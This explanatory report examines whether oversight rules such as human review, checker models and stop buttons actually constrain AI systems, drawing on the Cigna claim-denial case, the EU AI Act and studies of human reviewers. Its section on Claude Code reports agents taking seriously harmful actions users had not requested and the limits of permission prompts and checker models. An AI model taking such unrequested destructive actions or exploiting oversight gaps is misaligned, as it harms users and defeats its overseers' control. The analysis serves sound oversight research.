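# When regulation relies on design features that do not constrain AI systems

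## What it takes for a safeguard to constrain a system

Laws, technical standards and company policies on artificial intelligence often try to prevent harm through particular features of how a system is built or deployed. A rule may require a person to review the system's outputs, or a second AI model to inspect the first. It may attach duties to any model whose training used more than a set amount of computation, limit who can use a powerful model, or require a stop button. Each of these features is an architectural safeguard, meaning one that a rule names as protection against harm. Whether the feature protects anyone is a separate, factual question, because a feature can satisfy the rule without reducing the harm. A safeguard constrains a system, or binds it, if it makes some harmful outcome impossible or measurably rarer under real conditions of use.

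One well-documented case, from American health insurance, involved software much simpler than present-day AI. Insurance laws and regulations in many US states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, obtained internal records showing how Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers, handled these reviews for some routine claims. Software called PxDx ("procedure to diagnosis") compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepted it. Mismatches went to a medical director, who signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Former employees said the doctors did not see patient records. A former executive recalled that some colleagues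 had wondered whether the process satisfied the law, and that the legal department had approved it.

Cigna rejects this account. In its public reply, Cigna (2023) described PxDx as simple code-matching, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", which speeds up payment and runs only after the patient has been treated. The courts have not settled whether the reviews were lawful. Courthouse News reported that a federal judge let part of a class action go ahead because Cigna's own terms called for a medical director to evaluate the need for care. According to an August 2026 filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026), the parties were still gathering evidence, with trial then set for 30 November 2027. On the former employees' account, a doctor signed, as the rule required, but saw nothing that could have exposed a wrong denial. Whatever the court decides, the same structure can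 arise with AI.

### Rules about means, results and management

A regulator who wants fewer wrong denials, or fewer harmful AI outputs, can intervene at different points in a firm's work. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) divides that work into planning, acting and output stages, and sorts rules by the stage they target. A design rule ("technology-based" in the paper) prescribes equipment or steps. A performance rule prescribes the result and leaves the means to the firm. A management rule requires the firm to study its own risks, write procedures to address them and, usually, show that it follows those procedures.

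One example of a management rule comes from food safety. Under the HACCP system, a US meat plant must identify the hazards at every stage of processing, pick the points at which it can control them, set a limit for each point and keep records. The Department of Agriculture inspects the plan and the records, but the plant chooses the limits. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) illustrates performance rules with the vegetation beside a railway line. A regulator can require the railway to keep vegetation from becoming a fire hazard, which leaves much to judgement, or to keep it at least three feet from the track, which an inspector can check with a tape measure. A design rule for the same problem would tell the railway how often to mow.

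Every design rule contains a prediction, because it specifies features "that the regulator believes will lead to the desired social outputs", as Coglianese and Lazer put it in a footnote. If that belief is wrong, a firm can comply fully while the harm continues.

Regulators still have reasons to write such rules. A design rule is easy to write because its author only has to name a feature, not decide how much harm is tolerable. It is also easy to inspect. An official can confirm in an afternoon that a review team or a stop button exists, but to find the rate of wrongful denials, someone competent has to re-examine a sample of cases. Coglianese and colleagues, summarising a workshop of researchers and officials from a dozen US agencies, add that performance rules depend on information that agencies often cannot get. When the harm is a rare catastrophe, nobody can measure performance directly,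 so someone has to predict it, and others can dispute the prediction. Some firms would also rather have instructions than pay to work out their own way to meet a target. These pressures have persisted even though US presidential orders since the early 1990s have told agencies to specify performance objectives wherever feasible, as The Regulatory Review's *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards* recounts.

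Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules are viable where the government can measure the outcome, or a good proxy for it, at low cost. They consider design rules viable where firms operate in similar ways and their technology stays stable, because one prescription then fits most firms for a long time. AI seems poorly suited to either kind of rule, because deployments differ widely, developers replace models within months, and many harms surface late or are never traced to the system. On this analysis, AI is a natural candidate for management rules.

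That conclusion comes with a condition, which the paper derives from a small model. A firm under a management rule decides first whether to plan and then whether to carry out the plan, weighing the cost of planning, the penalties for not planning and for not carrying out a plan, and the payoff from carrying it out. If carrying out the plan pays for itself, the regulator need only require planning. If it is a net cost to the firm, the regulator must also detect and punish firms that plan but do nothing further. Careful review tends to be a net cost. The executive who developed PxDx told ProPublica that manually reviewing each rejection would mean hiring many more medical directors. If a regulator enforces a duty to have reviewers only by checking that they exist, firms have an incentive to use the cheapest reviewers that pass the check.

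### Three conditions from computer security

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) is the report of a panel advising the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Commercial operating systems of the time had protective controls, but their designers had assumed well-meaning users, so the controls contained accidents and did little against someone who was trying to get past them.

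The panel recommended building around a "reference monitor". Whenever a program tries to use a file, a device or another program, this component checks the attempt against a list of what the user behind the program may do. Three conditions decide whether it enforces anything:

- Every access must pass through it. If some programs can skip the check, those programs become part of the security system and must meet the same standard.
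- Nobody can tamper with it, since a user who can alter the check can switch it off.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise no one can know that the first two conditions hold.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but it was not a reference monitor because it did not check every access. To read or write data, a program had to call on the operating system, most of which ran with the memory check suspended. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions it was far too large to analyse completely. Testers had also broken into it repeatedly.

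The study also gives reasons to doubt that such break-in tests prove a system is safe. A successful attack reveals a flaw, but a failed one leaves the system's security unknown, because the result depends heavily on who was attacking.

A spending cap written in a few lines of ordinary code can come close to meeting these conditions if the payment system routes every transaction through it and the AI system cannot edit it. Human reviewers and checker models fail the third condition, because nobody can exhaustively test a doctor's attention or a large neural network. (Checker models are separate AI models that inspect another model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them.) Reviewing medical denials is also harder than a reference monitor's task, which is only to decide whether an access is on a list, because no such list exists for deciding whether a denial is wrong. The PxDx procedure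 could fully meet the first condition by requiring a signature on every denial, even if nobody checked whether the denials were right.

### How much harm a review step leaves

Where verification is out of reach, the fallback is to estimate how much harm the review removes. Let e be the share of a system's outputs that are harmful, and c the share of outputs that someone reviews. Let d be the detection rate, meaning the share of the errors put before a reviewer that the reviewer catches. Let a be the share of those catches on which the reviewer can act in time. Review then stops a fraction c·d·a of the harmful outputs, and the harmful share that remains is

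e(1 − c·d·a)

Suppose that 5% of a system's outputs are harmful, and that human reviewers see 90% of all outputs, notice half of the harmful ones they see, and can act in time on 80% of those they notice. In a batch of 10,000 outputs, 500 are harmful. Reviewers see 450 of these, notice 225 and stop 180, so 320 get through, or 3.2% of the batch. Although reviewers see 90% of outputs, they stop only 36% of the harmful ones.

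Because the terms multiply, their product can't exceed the smallest one. Extending review to every output only lowers the remaining harm to 3.0%, while raising the detection rate from 0.5 to 0.9 instead lowers it to about 1.8%. To cut harm tenfold, c·d·a must reach 0.9, so each term must be at least 0.9. If a rule only requires a reviewer, it affects c, the term an inspector can most easily check from a log, but the full 5% remains if either of the other two terms is zero.

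In the Cigna case, c was 1 for the claims that PxDx flagged for denial. According to the former employees, nobody opened the patient's file, so d was zero for any error that only the file could reveal. Patients could appeal, which amounts to a second review, but Cigna expected them to appeal 5% of denials, according to a company document cited by ProPublica. If patients appealed wrongful denials at that rate and every appeal succeeded, 95% of the wrongful denials would still stand. The patient at the centre of the story, a physician, lost his first appeal over a $350 blood test and won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test.

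The formula is a working tool, not a legal test, and it simplifies in several ways. Strictly, c should be the share of *harmful* outputs that reach a reviewer. That share is higher than the overall share if reviewers pick out risky cases, and lower if harmful outputs look routine. The formula leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who blocks everything gets a perfect d while making the system useless. It also gives trivial and fatal errors the same weight. Finally, adding a check may change e, because people who expect the check may take less care before it.

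The hardest term to learn is usually d, because a reviewer's own records don't show the errors the reviewer missed. One way to estimate it is a seeded-error test, which involves slipping known errors into the reviewer's ordinary work and counting how many the reviewer flags. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, would show up in this test as a low d.

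### The AI Act in outline

Many of the rules that rely on such safeguards are in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers, as defined in the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A company that sells software for sorting job applications is a provider, and an employer that uses the software is a deployer. A firm that builds such a tool for its own use is both.

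The AI Act places its heaviest duties for AI systems, including human oversight under Article 14, on high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product already regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I, or because it has a sensitive use listed in Annex III. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act* overview include robot-assisted surgery, exam scoring, recruitment and credit scoring. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter, with duties that depend on a model's capabilities.

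A provider uses a conformity assessment to show that a high-risk system meets the requirements. For most Annex III uses, the provider carries out this assessment itself. Harmonised standards, which are technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can make this easier because a system that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. By October 2026 only one had appeared, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline.

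The Act contains all three kinds of rule. Its requirements for a risk management system and a quality management system are management rules. Its ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026, is much closer to a performance rule. The ban covers systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack adequate safeguards. According to a recital to the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the harm. A filter that does not work would not meet that description.

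The same amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed the high-risk duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, days before many of those duties would have begun to apply (Future of Privacy Forum, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The European Parliament and Council cited late standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The Act's general application date remained 2 August 2026, by which time the chapter on general-purpose models had already applied for a year. High-risk systems that reach the market before the new dates are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

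## What laws ask of human reviewers

The AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them "effectively" while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, paragraph 1). The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both in the system's intended use and under misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee (paragraph 2). The oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting (paragraph 3). The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

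These paragraphs resemble a performance rule, because they name a result, but they give no figure for how much risk has to go. Paragraph 4 reads more like a design rule. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables its overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". For a tool that ranks job applicants, with a recruiter as the overseer, the five abilities might look like this:

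| Ability | What a provider could show on paper | What would have to be true in use |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | A manual with accuracy figures and known weaknesses; a monitoring dashboard | The recruiter knows which applicants the tool tends to misjudge, and notices when its rankings shift |
| (b) Stay aware of automation bias | An on-screen warning; a training module | The recruiter still questions doubtful rankings late in the day, after hundreds of good ones |
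| (c) Interpret the output correctly | An explanation beside each score | The explanation reflects how the tool reached the score, and the recruiter knows what the score does not measure |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | An override button | The recruiter has the time, information and standing to use it, and uses it mostly when the tool is wrong |
| (e) Intervene, or stop the system safely | A stop control and a record of its tests | Someone notices the problem in time and may press the button without asking a manager |

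A provider can prepare everything in the middle column before it sells its product. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers makers of recruitment tools a compliance checklist for Article 14. Its questions include who is responsible for oversight, at which stages oversight takes place and whether the overseers have adequate training. These are sensible questions, but a provider could answer each of them with a document. The right-hand column describes how recruiters behave in a particular office, and someone has to watch them work or test them to find that out.

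The first three abilities mainly affect the detection rate, and the last two mainly affect whether the reviewer can act in time. Article 14 sets no minimum for either.

Logs only partly close this gap. The Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, but *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can formally satisfy that duty and still fail to support oversight if nobody can use it to establish the facts on which a legal finding depends. For example, an entry showing that a recruiter clicked "accept" at 14:02 doesn't show whether the recruiter had opened the application. In its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), the European Commission promised separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, which may eventually give more detail. It also noted that only the EU's Court of Justice can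 interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The two-person check and the deployer's staff

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter duty for remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a watchlist. The deployer must not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. No other part of Article 14 specifies how many outputs a person must check.

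Two signatures would show compliance on paper, but how much the second reviewer adds depends on how independent the two are. Suppose each catches half of the false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, a false match gets past both a quarter of the time, so together they catch 75%. If the second always goes along with the first, they catch 50%, the same as one person working alone. Even reviewers who never confer may make the same mistakes, because both are looking at the same blurred image. EU or national law can also waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a wrong match can deprive someone of their liberty.

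The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's duties. Under paragraph 2, a deployer must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions for use and monitor the system. Paragraph 3 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's oversight measures. The article sets no maximum caseload or minimum time per case. A provider could include such limits in its instructions, and the deployer would then have to follow them, but this would make the provider's product more expensive to use.

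The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, says in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* that compliance teams tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this satisfies Article 26(2). Cigna could have produced such a chart too, since qualified doctors signed its denials.

### The automation bias clause

Statutes rarely name a psychological bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, know of no earlier EU law that does, and they found little in the drafting history to explain why lawmakers named only automation bias. Reviewers can also err in the other direction through algorithm aversion, a tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when the algorithm is more accurate.

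Laux and Ruschemeier's main objection is that the clause requires awareness of the bias but does not address its causes. Psychologists link over-reliance to the way an interface presents information, tiredness, workload, the complexity of the task, training, and whether reviewers have to answer for the outcome. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, while the deployer controls much of the rest. Yet the clause addresses only the provider, and Article 26 does not mention automation bias. A provider might therefore treat the clause as a duty to notify and add a paragraph to the manual. Halving a reviewer's caseload could well do more good, but the clause doesn't require it because a smaller caseload wouldn't make the reviewer more aware of the bias.

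A provider worried about breaching the clause might also design the system to present its outputs as doubtful, so that reviewers overrule them too often. The extra errors would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

Laux and Ruschemeier answer their own objection by treating effectiveness as the legal standard for the article's other requirements, because paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively". Under that standard, a warning that changes nobody's behaviour would not be enough, and the provider would have to check whether its measures work. If reviewers still over-rely on the system, that could be evidence of a breach, which carries a substantial fine. Laux and Ruschemeier also consider it plausible, though not settled, that a deployer's duty to assign competent and supported staff covers the causes of over-reliance that the deployer controls.

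Under this reading, which fits the article's wording, empty oversight is already illegal, but a breach is hard to prove. One bad decision is weak evidence, because careful reviewers make mistakes too, and re-running the review as an experiment would usually cost too much. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what the reviewers had been told about the bias and check time stamps for signs of inattention. The 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors reportedly averaged per denial would presumably be such a sign.

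The parties may also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a provider that treats a hiring tool as fair if each minority group's selection rate is at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. By the provider's measure, a recruiter who accepts this result has missed an error. But a court might find no discrimination, because EU discrimination law relies more on context than on fixed ratios. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, so that the benchmark can change as the evidence does.

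### Green's survey of 41 policies

Many other rules depend on a human reviewer. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten manuals, policies and court cases about contested risk-assessment tools in the United States. He sorted them by their central principle, from the least demanding to the most:

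- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best known is the EU's data protection law, the GDPR.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. A Canadian directive, for instance, requires a human to make the final decision wherever a federal agency's decision is likely to have a high impact.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. They include a Washington State law on facial recognition and the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act.

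None of the seven defines "meaningful" precisely, but Green finds three recurring components: the reviewer can override the system, understands how it works, and weighs all relevant information instead of relying on its output. Article 14(4) now requires much the same.

Green's first finding is that people cannot reliably do what these policies require of them. Read literally, the "solely" category excludes any decision with even token human involvement. For the other two groups of policies, he cites experiments and field studies in which people often overrule algorithms or defer to them when they shouldn't. He argues that this is to be expected, because agencies adopt algorithms for predicting better than their staff do and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes, which is harder than making the predictions themselves. As a partial exception, he notes an evaluation of a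 child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors.

Green's second finding is that review requirements lend legitimacy to flawed systems. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. The court knew of criticisms of the tool and ordered that a list of them accompany it. It then upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that the score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it may only support sentences that judges would have passed anyway. Requiring discretion let the court approve the tool without deciding whether it was accurate and fair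 enough to use.

Green applies the same logic to overrides. Some official guidance warns that a process may count as automated if the human agrees with the algorithm too often, which makes frequent disagreement look like a sign of quality. But a reviewer who overruled the algorithm at random would also disagree with it often. If officials would trust an algorithm only when people often override it, Green argues, they should improve it or stop using it.

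The evidence for the second finding is thinner than for the first. Green uses cases to show how officials and courts invoke human review to defend a tool, but he does not measure whether requiring review leads agencies to adopt more algorithms, or worse ones. Governments have continued to rely on human review. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes it as the default safeguard in recent US policy on government AI, and warns that policymakers "may confuse human presence with human judgment".

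### Producing a decision and correcting it

Some of the difficulty arises because laws use similar words for different human roles. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two roles by what happens if the person does nothing. The role is constitutive if no decision can be made without the person, as when a computer acts only after a human approves. It is corrective if the system proceeds by default but the person can block or change the result, as when a computer gives a human a limited time to object before it acts.

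Baum and Laux argue that oversight under Article 14 is a corrective role, but that the overseer must also be systematically prepared to monitor the system and in a position to intervene and substantially reduce the risks. A recruiter who has to click "approve" on every rejection helps produce the decisions, but if the recruiter never considers disagreeing, nobody is overseeing the tool. A colleague who can halt the tool and has time to watch it properly may protect applicants better without approving any decisions.

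The roles are easy to confuse because one person often holds both, and because a human determines the outcome in either role whenever they intervene. The laws add to the confusion. Article 22 of the GDPR, as worded, concerns whether a human took part in the decision, while Article 14 of the AI Act concerns whether a human could have corrected it, and legal writing often treats the two as equivalent. Sebastian Schwemer and Ida Koivisto's *A Warm Body in the Loop* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) finds provisions on oversight, intervention and after-the-fact review scattered across the EU's AI, data protection and platform laws, and calls for a shared vocabulary.

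Even Article 14 mixes the roles. Its fourth paragraph describes someone who can override or stop a running system. The two-person check in its fifth paragraph is a gate by Baum and Laux's definition, because the deployer may not act on a match until both people confirm it.

Combining the roles also makes oversight worse, because someone who has to keep a process moving is badly placed to doubt it. Where an organisation can't separate them, Baum and Laux suggest that an independent person should review patterns across many decisions, or that the system should show reviewers where their judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

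### How a review duty can move blame

A person who signs a decision is easy to blame for it afterwards. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had limited control over, which protects the technological system rather than the person.

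One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. Other valves, which should have let in backup water, had been closed since a test two days earlier, and no indicator in the control room showed this. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water level. They had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full, so they concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". In Article 14's terms, the operators could override the machinery, but its design prevented them from understanding what it was doing.

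A review duty can produce the same mismatch, because it gives the reviewer formal control over each outcome while others choose the system, its interface and the caseload. Green describes the aftermath of a case in which Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The technology vendors blamed the officers for misusing the system. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. But the department's leadership had chosen the system, which by the chief's account was wrong 96% of the time.

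Elish and Green object that blaming the people on the spot draws attention away from those who had more control, though neither claims that the people on the spot did everything right. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, a safety driver was at the wheel to monitor the car and take over in an emergency. At the time Elish wrote, the driver faced possible criminal charges.

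The AI Act offers reviewers some protection, since Articles 14 and 26 impose duties on providers and deployers rather than on them. But it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a reviewer. Article 26(2) may even help the employer's case, because a reviewer who officially had the competence and authority to stop a bad decision will find it harder to explain why it went through.

### Agents that take many steps

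An approval step needs a decision that a person can review, but AI agents, which pursue a goal through long series of actions, often don't present one. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and accepts or declines meetings, dozens of items an hour. At 40 an hour, it would handle 320 items in an eight-hour day. Checking each for one minute would take the research leader more than five hours, leaving little reason to use the agent.

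Reviewers could also miss the harm even if they checked every action and caught every bad one. Suppose the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a good reason, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because they tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to that pattern, but no single refusal reveals it. Reviewing weekly totals may show the pattern only after the students have gone without help.

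Lawyers have reached similar conclusions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring graduated oversight, with the kind of oversight depending on the action, and finds that no existing infrastructure for controlling agents at runtime provides this. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) examines the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and observes that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request. They are much weaker when the harm emerges from a long sequence of actions that each look harmless.

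Baum and colleagues propose moving much of the human's work to before the agent starts. The person who delegates the task writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content. For the research leader, it might state the agent's purposes (keep the calendar workable), the limits of its authority (never send unpublished manuscripts outside the group), the considerations it should weigh (students come before journalists) and when to hand a matter back to her (a third refusal to the same student). Afterwards, she inspects what the agent did and revises the agenda.

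These four kinds of content would not bind an agent equally well. Ordinary code outside the agent's control can enforce a ban on sending certain files, just as it can enforce a spending cap. No simple check can tell whether the agent gave students enough weight, so compliance there depends on how well developers have trained the agent and how carefully someone reads its records. A trigger is easy to enforce if it is based on a count, but not if it relies on the agent to recognise its own uncertainty. Once a trigger fires, the matter goes to a human reviewer, and the usual weaknesses of human review apply.

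Baum and colleagues offer a philosophical account, not an experiment, and they concede that written agendas and regular inspections could turn into "oversight theatre". They consider advance limits arguably compatible with Article 14 and keep live intervention as a complement. A deployer would need live intervention anyway, because Article 14 requires that overseers can monitor the system and stop it while it is in use.

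The proposal also changes who has to answer for harm. The person who set the agenda owes an explanation even if she was not at fault, and the provider owes one if the system failed to carry out the agenda. This seems fair for a research leader who chose the agent herself, but an employee who has to write limits for an agent her employer selected could end up in much the same position as the safety driver in Arizona.

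## How well people catch AI errors

Whether a required reviewer reduces harm depends heavily on the share of AI errors they catch, which the AI Act and similar laws don't specify. Researchers have measured this share, or something close to it, in experiments with software testers, doctors, teachers, recruiters and bankers. The tasks differ too much for one figure to cover them all, but reviewers often missed a large share of the errors, sometimes even when they had everything they needed to spot them.

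### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, is an agent that writes and runs software on the user's computer. By default, it used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing these prompts with "auto mode", in which a checker model inspects each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a trial comparing auto mode with the approval prompts.

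Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

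Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people, and Anthropic doesn't say whether its timing was random. If people who click quickly are also more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, some of the drop reflects differences between testers rather than fatigue. Fatigue can't be the main reason testers missed dangerous commands, because even those near the start of a session approved about 83% of them.

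Anthropic sells Claude Code and published these figures to support a change to it, so it had a reason to want the old prompts to look weak. The testers may also have been careless because they had no work of their own to lose. But they knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas in real use the danger can be subtle. The announcement doesn't give the number of safe commands that the testers or the classifier blocked in the trial, and a check can raise its detection rate simply by blocking more commands.

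Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, and used a model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, on the level of deleting rows from a live database. With auto mode, the share was 2.4%. This fits the trial but is weaker evidence, because nobody assigned the modes at random and the two groups of users may have been doing different work.

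Remaining harm is e(1 − c·d·a), where d is the detection rate, 0.136 in the trial. If a permission prompt appears before every command, c is 1, and because nothing runs until the user answers, a is also 1. Review then stops 136 of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the other 864 run. At the detection rate for early in a session, 830 run, and at the rate for late in a session, 950 run. At the classifier's rate of 0.89, 110 run, slightly short of a tenfold reduction.

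In practice c is below 1 because users turn the prompts off. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them. Nearly half of the active users of the command-line version have written rules that approve some commands in advance, and many of these rules are broad enough to let almost any command through. If dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, the sessions without prompts alone reduce c to 0.75, and about 898 of the 1,000 commands run.

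### Professionals reviewing in their own field

*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) summarises a randomised study of 48 physicians, published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026. An AI helped the physicians classify heart sounds, and the researchers lowered its accuracy in steps from 90% to 60%, then to 50%, and to 0% in the last block. In that block they also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues.

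At the start, when the AI was right 90% of the time, the physicians were about 81% accurate, which was worse than the system they were supposed to be checking. Their accuracy fell to about 58% in the last block, where the AI was wrong on every case, so they corrected roughly 58% of its errors there. This is far better than 13.6%, though guessing would score 50% if there were only two possible answers.

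When the AI went from nearly always right to always wrong, only six of the 48 participants said unprompted that it had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly. Article 14 expects overseers to be able to monitor a system for anomalies, and this change was about as large an anomaly as a reviewer could encounter.

The study also tested cognitive forcing, a common proposal for improving review. Reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's answer, so they are meant to notice when it disagrees. The technique did not improve performance. In the final block, the physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few physicians, part of that gap may be chance, but the result does not support requiring the technique by rule.

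Neely notes that the physicians performed a single diagnostic task in a laboratory, that 38% of them were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The first two limits could make the result look worse than it would be in ordinary practice. The third probably makes it look better, because a sudden failure should be easier to notice than a gradual one.

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a much easier task. Each teacher saw one piece of student work, a list marking each of its five answers right or wrong, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The suggestion was always wrong, because the work had either four right answers and deserved an 8, or one right answer and deserved a 2. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an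 AI grader. The teachers then entered the mark they thought was fair.

A teacher who left the suggested mark unchanged would have been 3 points off. When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers were about 1.4 points off on average if they thought it came from a colleague, and about 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22% of the average error under the human label. When the suggestion was too generous, teachers were between 1.8 and 1.9 points off, and the label made no significant difference.

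The AI label had a modest effect, and only on marks that were too low, which hurt the student. Teachers who were younger, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology seemed to defer most to the harsh AI mark, although the estimates for some of these groups overlap. The larger problem is that teachers left about half of the error or more in place under either label. They had the answer key, but they had little reason to try hard, since no real student's mark depended on the result and each completed survey earned a charity 50 cents. Teachers marking real work have more at stake, but they rarely have a list of which answers are right.

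These experiments concern plain mistakes, whereas Article 14 also aims to protect fundamental rights. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether people prevent an AI from causing discrimination. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured how much borrowed money they returned. They then trained models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" models left out both details.

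Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each picked one person from each of 12 pairs of these people, as if hiring or lending. Some got advice from a generic AI, some from a fair one, and some got none. They earned more if the person they picked had performed well. The researchers told those who got advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

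Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic AI, which was discriminatory, as readily as the fair one. Those who chose without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with the fair AI showed no such preference, and those with the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI's advice also led to discrimination against Italians.

The professionals often overruled the AI. Even when it rated one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report algorithm aversion, not automation bias. But an AI can still shift the overall pattern of decisions when reviewers often overrule it, because a small influence in one direction adds up over thousands of decisions.

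However, the experiment tested how professionals use an AI's advice more than how they oversee it. Nobody told them to look for discrimination, and they were paid for picking high performers, whom the generic AI predicted more accurately. People with a clear duty to prevent discrimination might do better. In *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), recruiters removed some bias. The AI's recommendations scored at most 0.699 on a measure of gender fairness, where higher is fairer. The shortlists that recruiters made from those recommendations scored 0.791, slightly below the 0.813 they reached when they searched without the AI.

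### Adding a person to an accurate system

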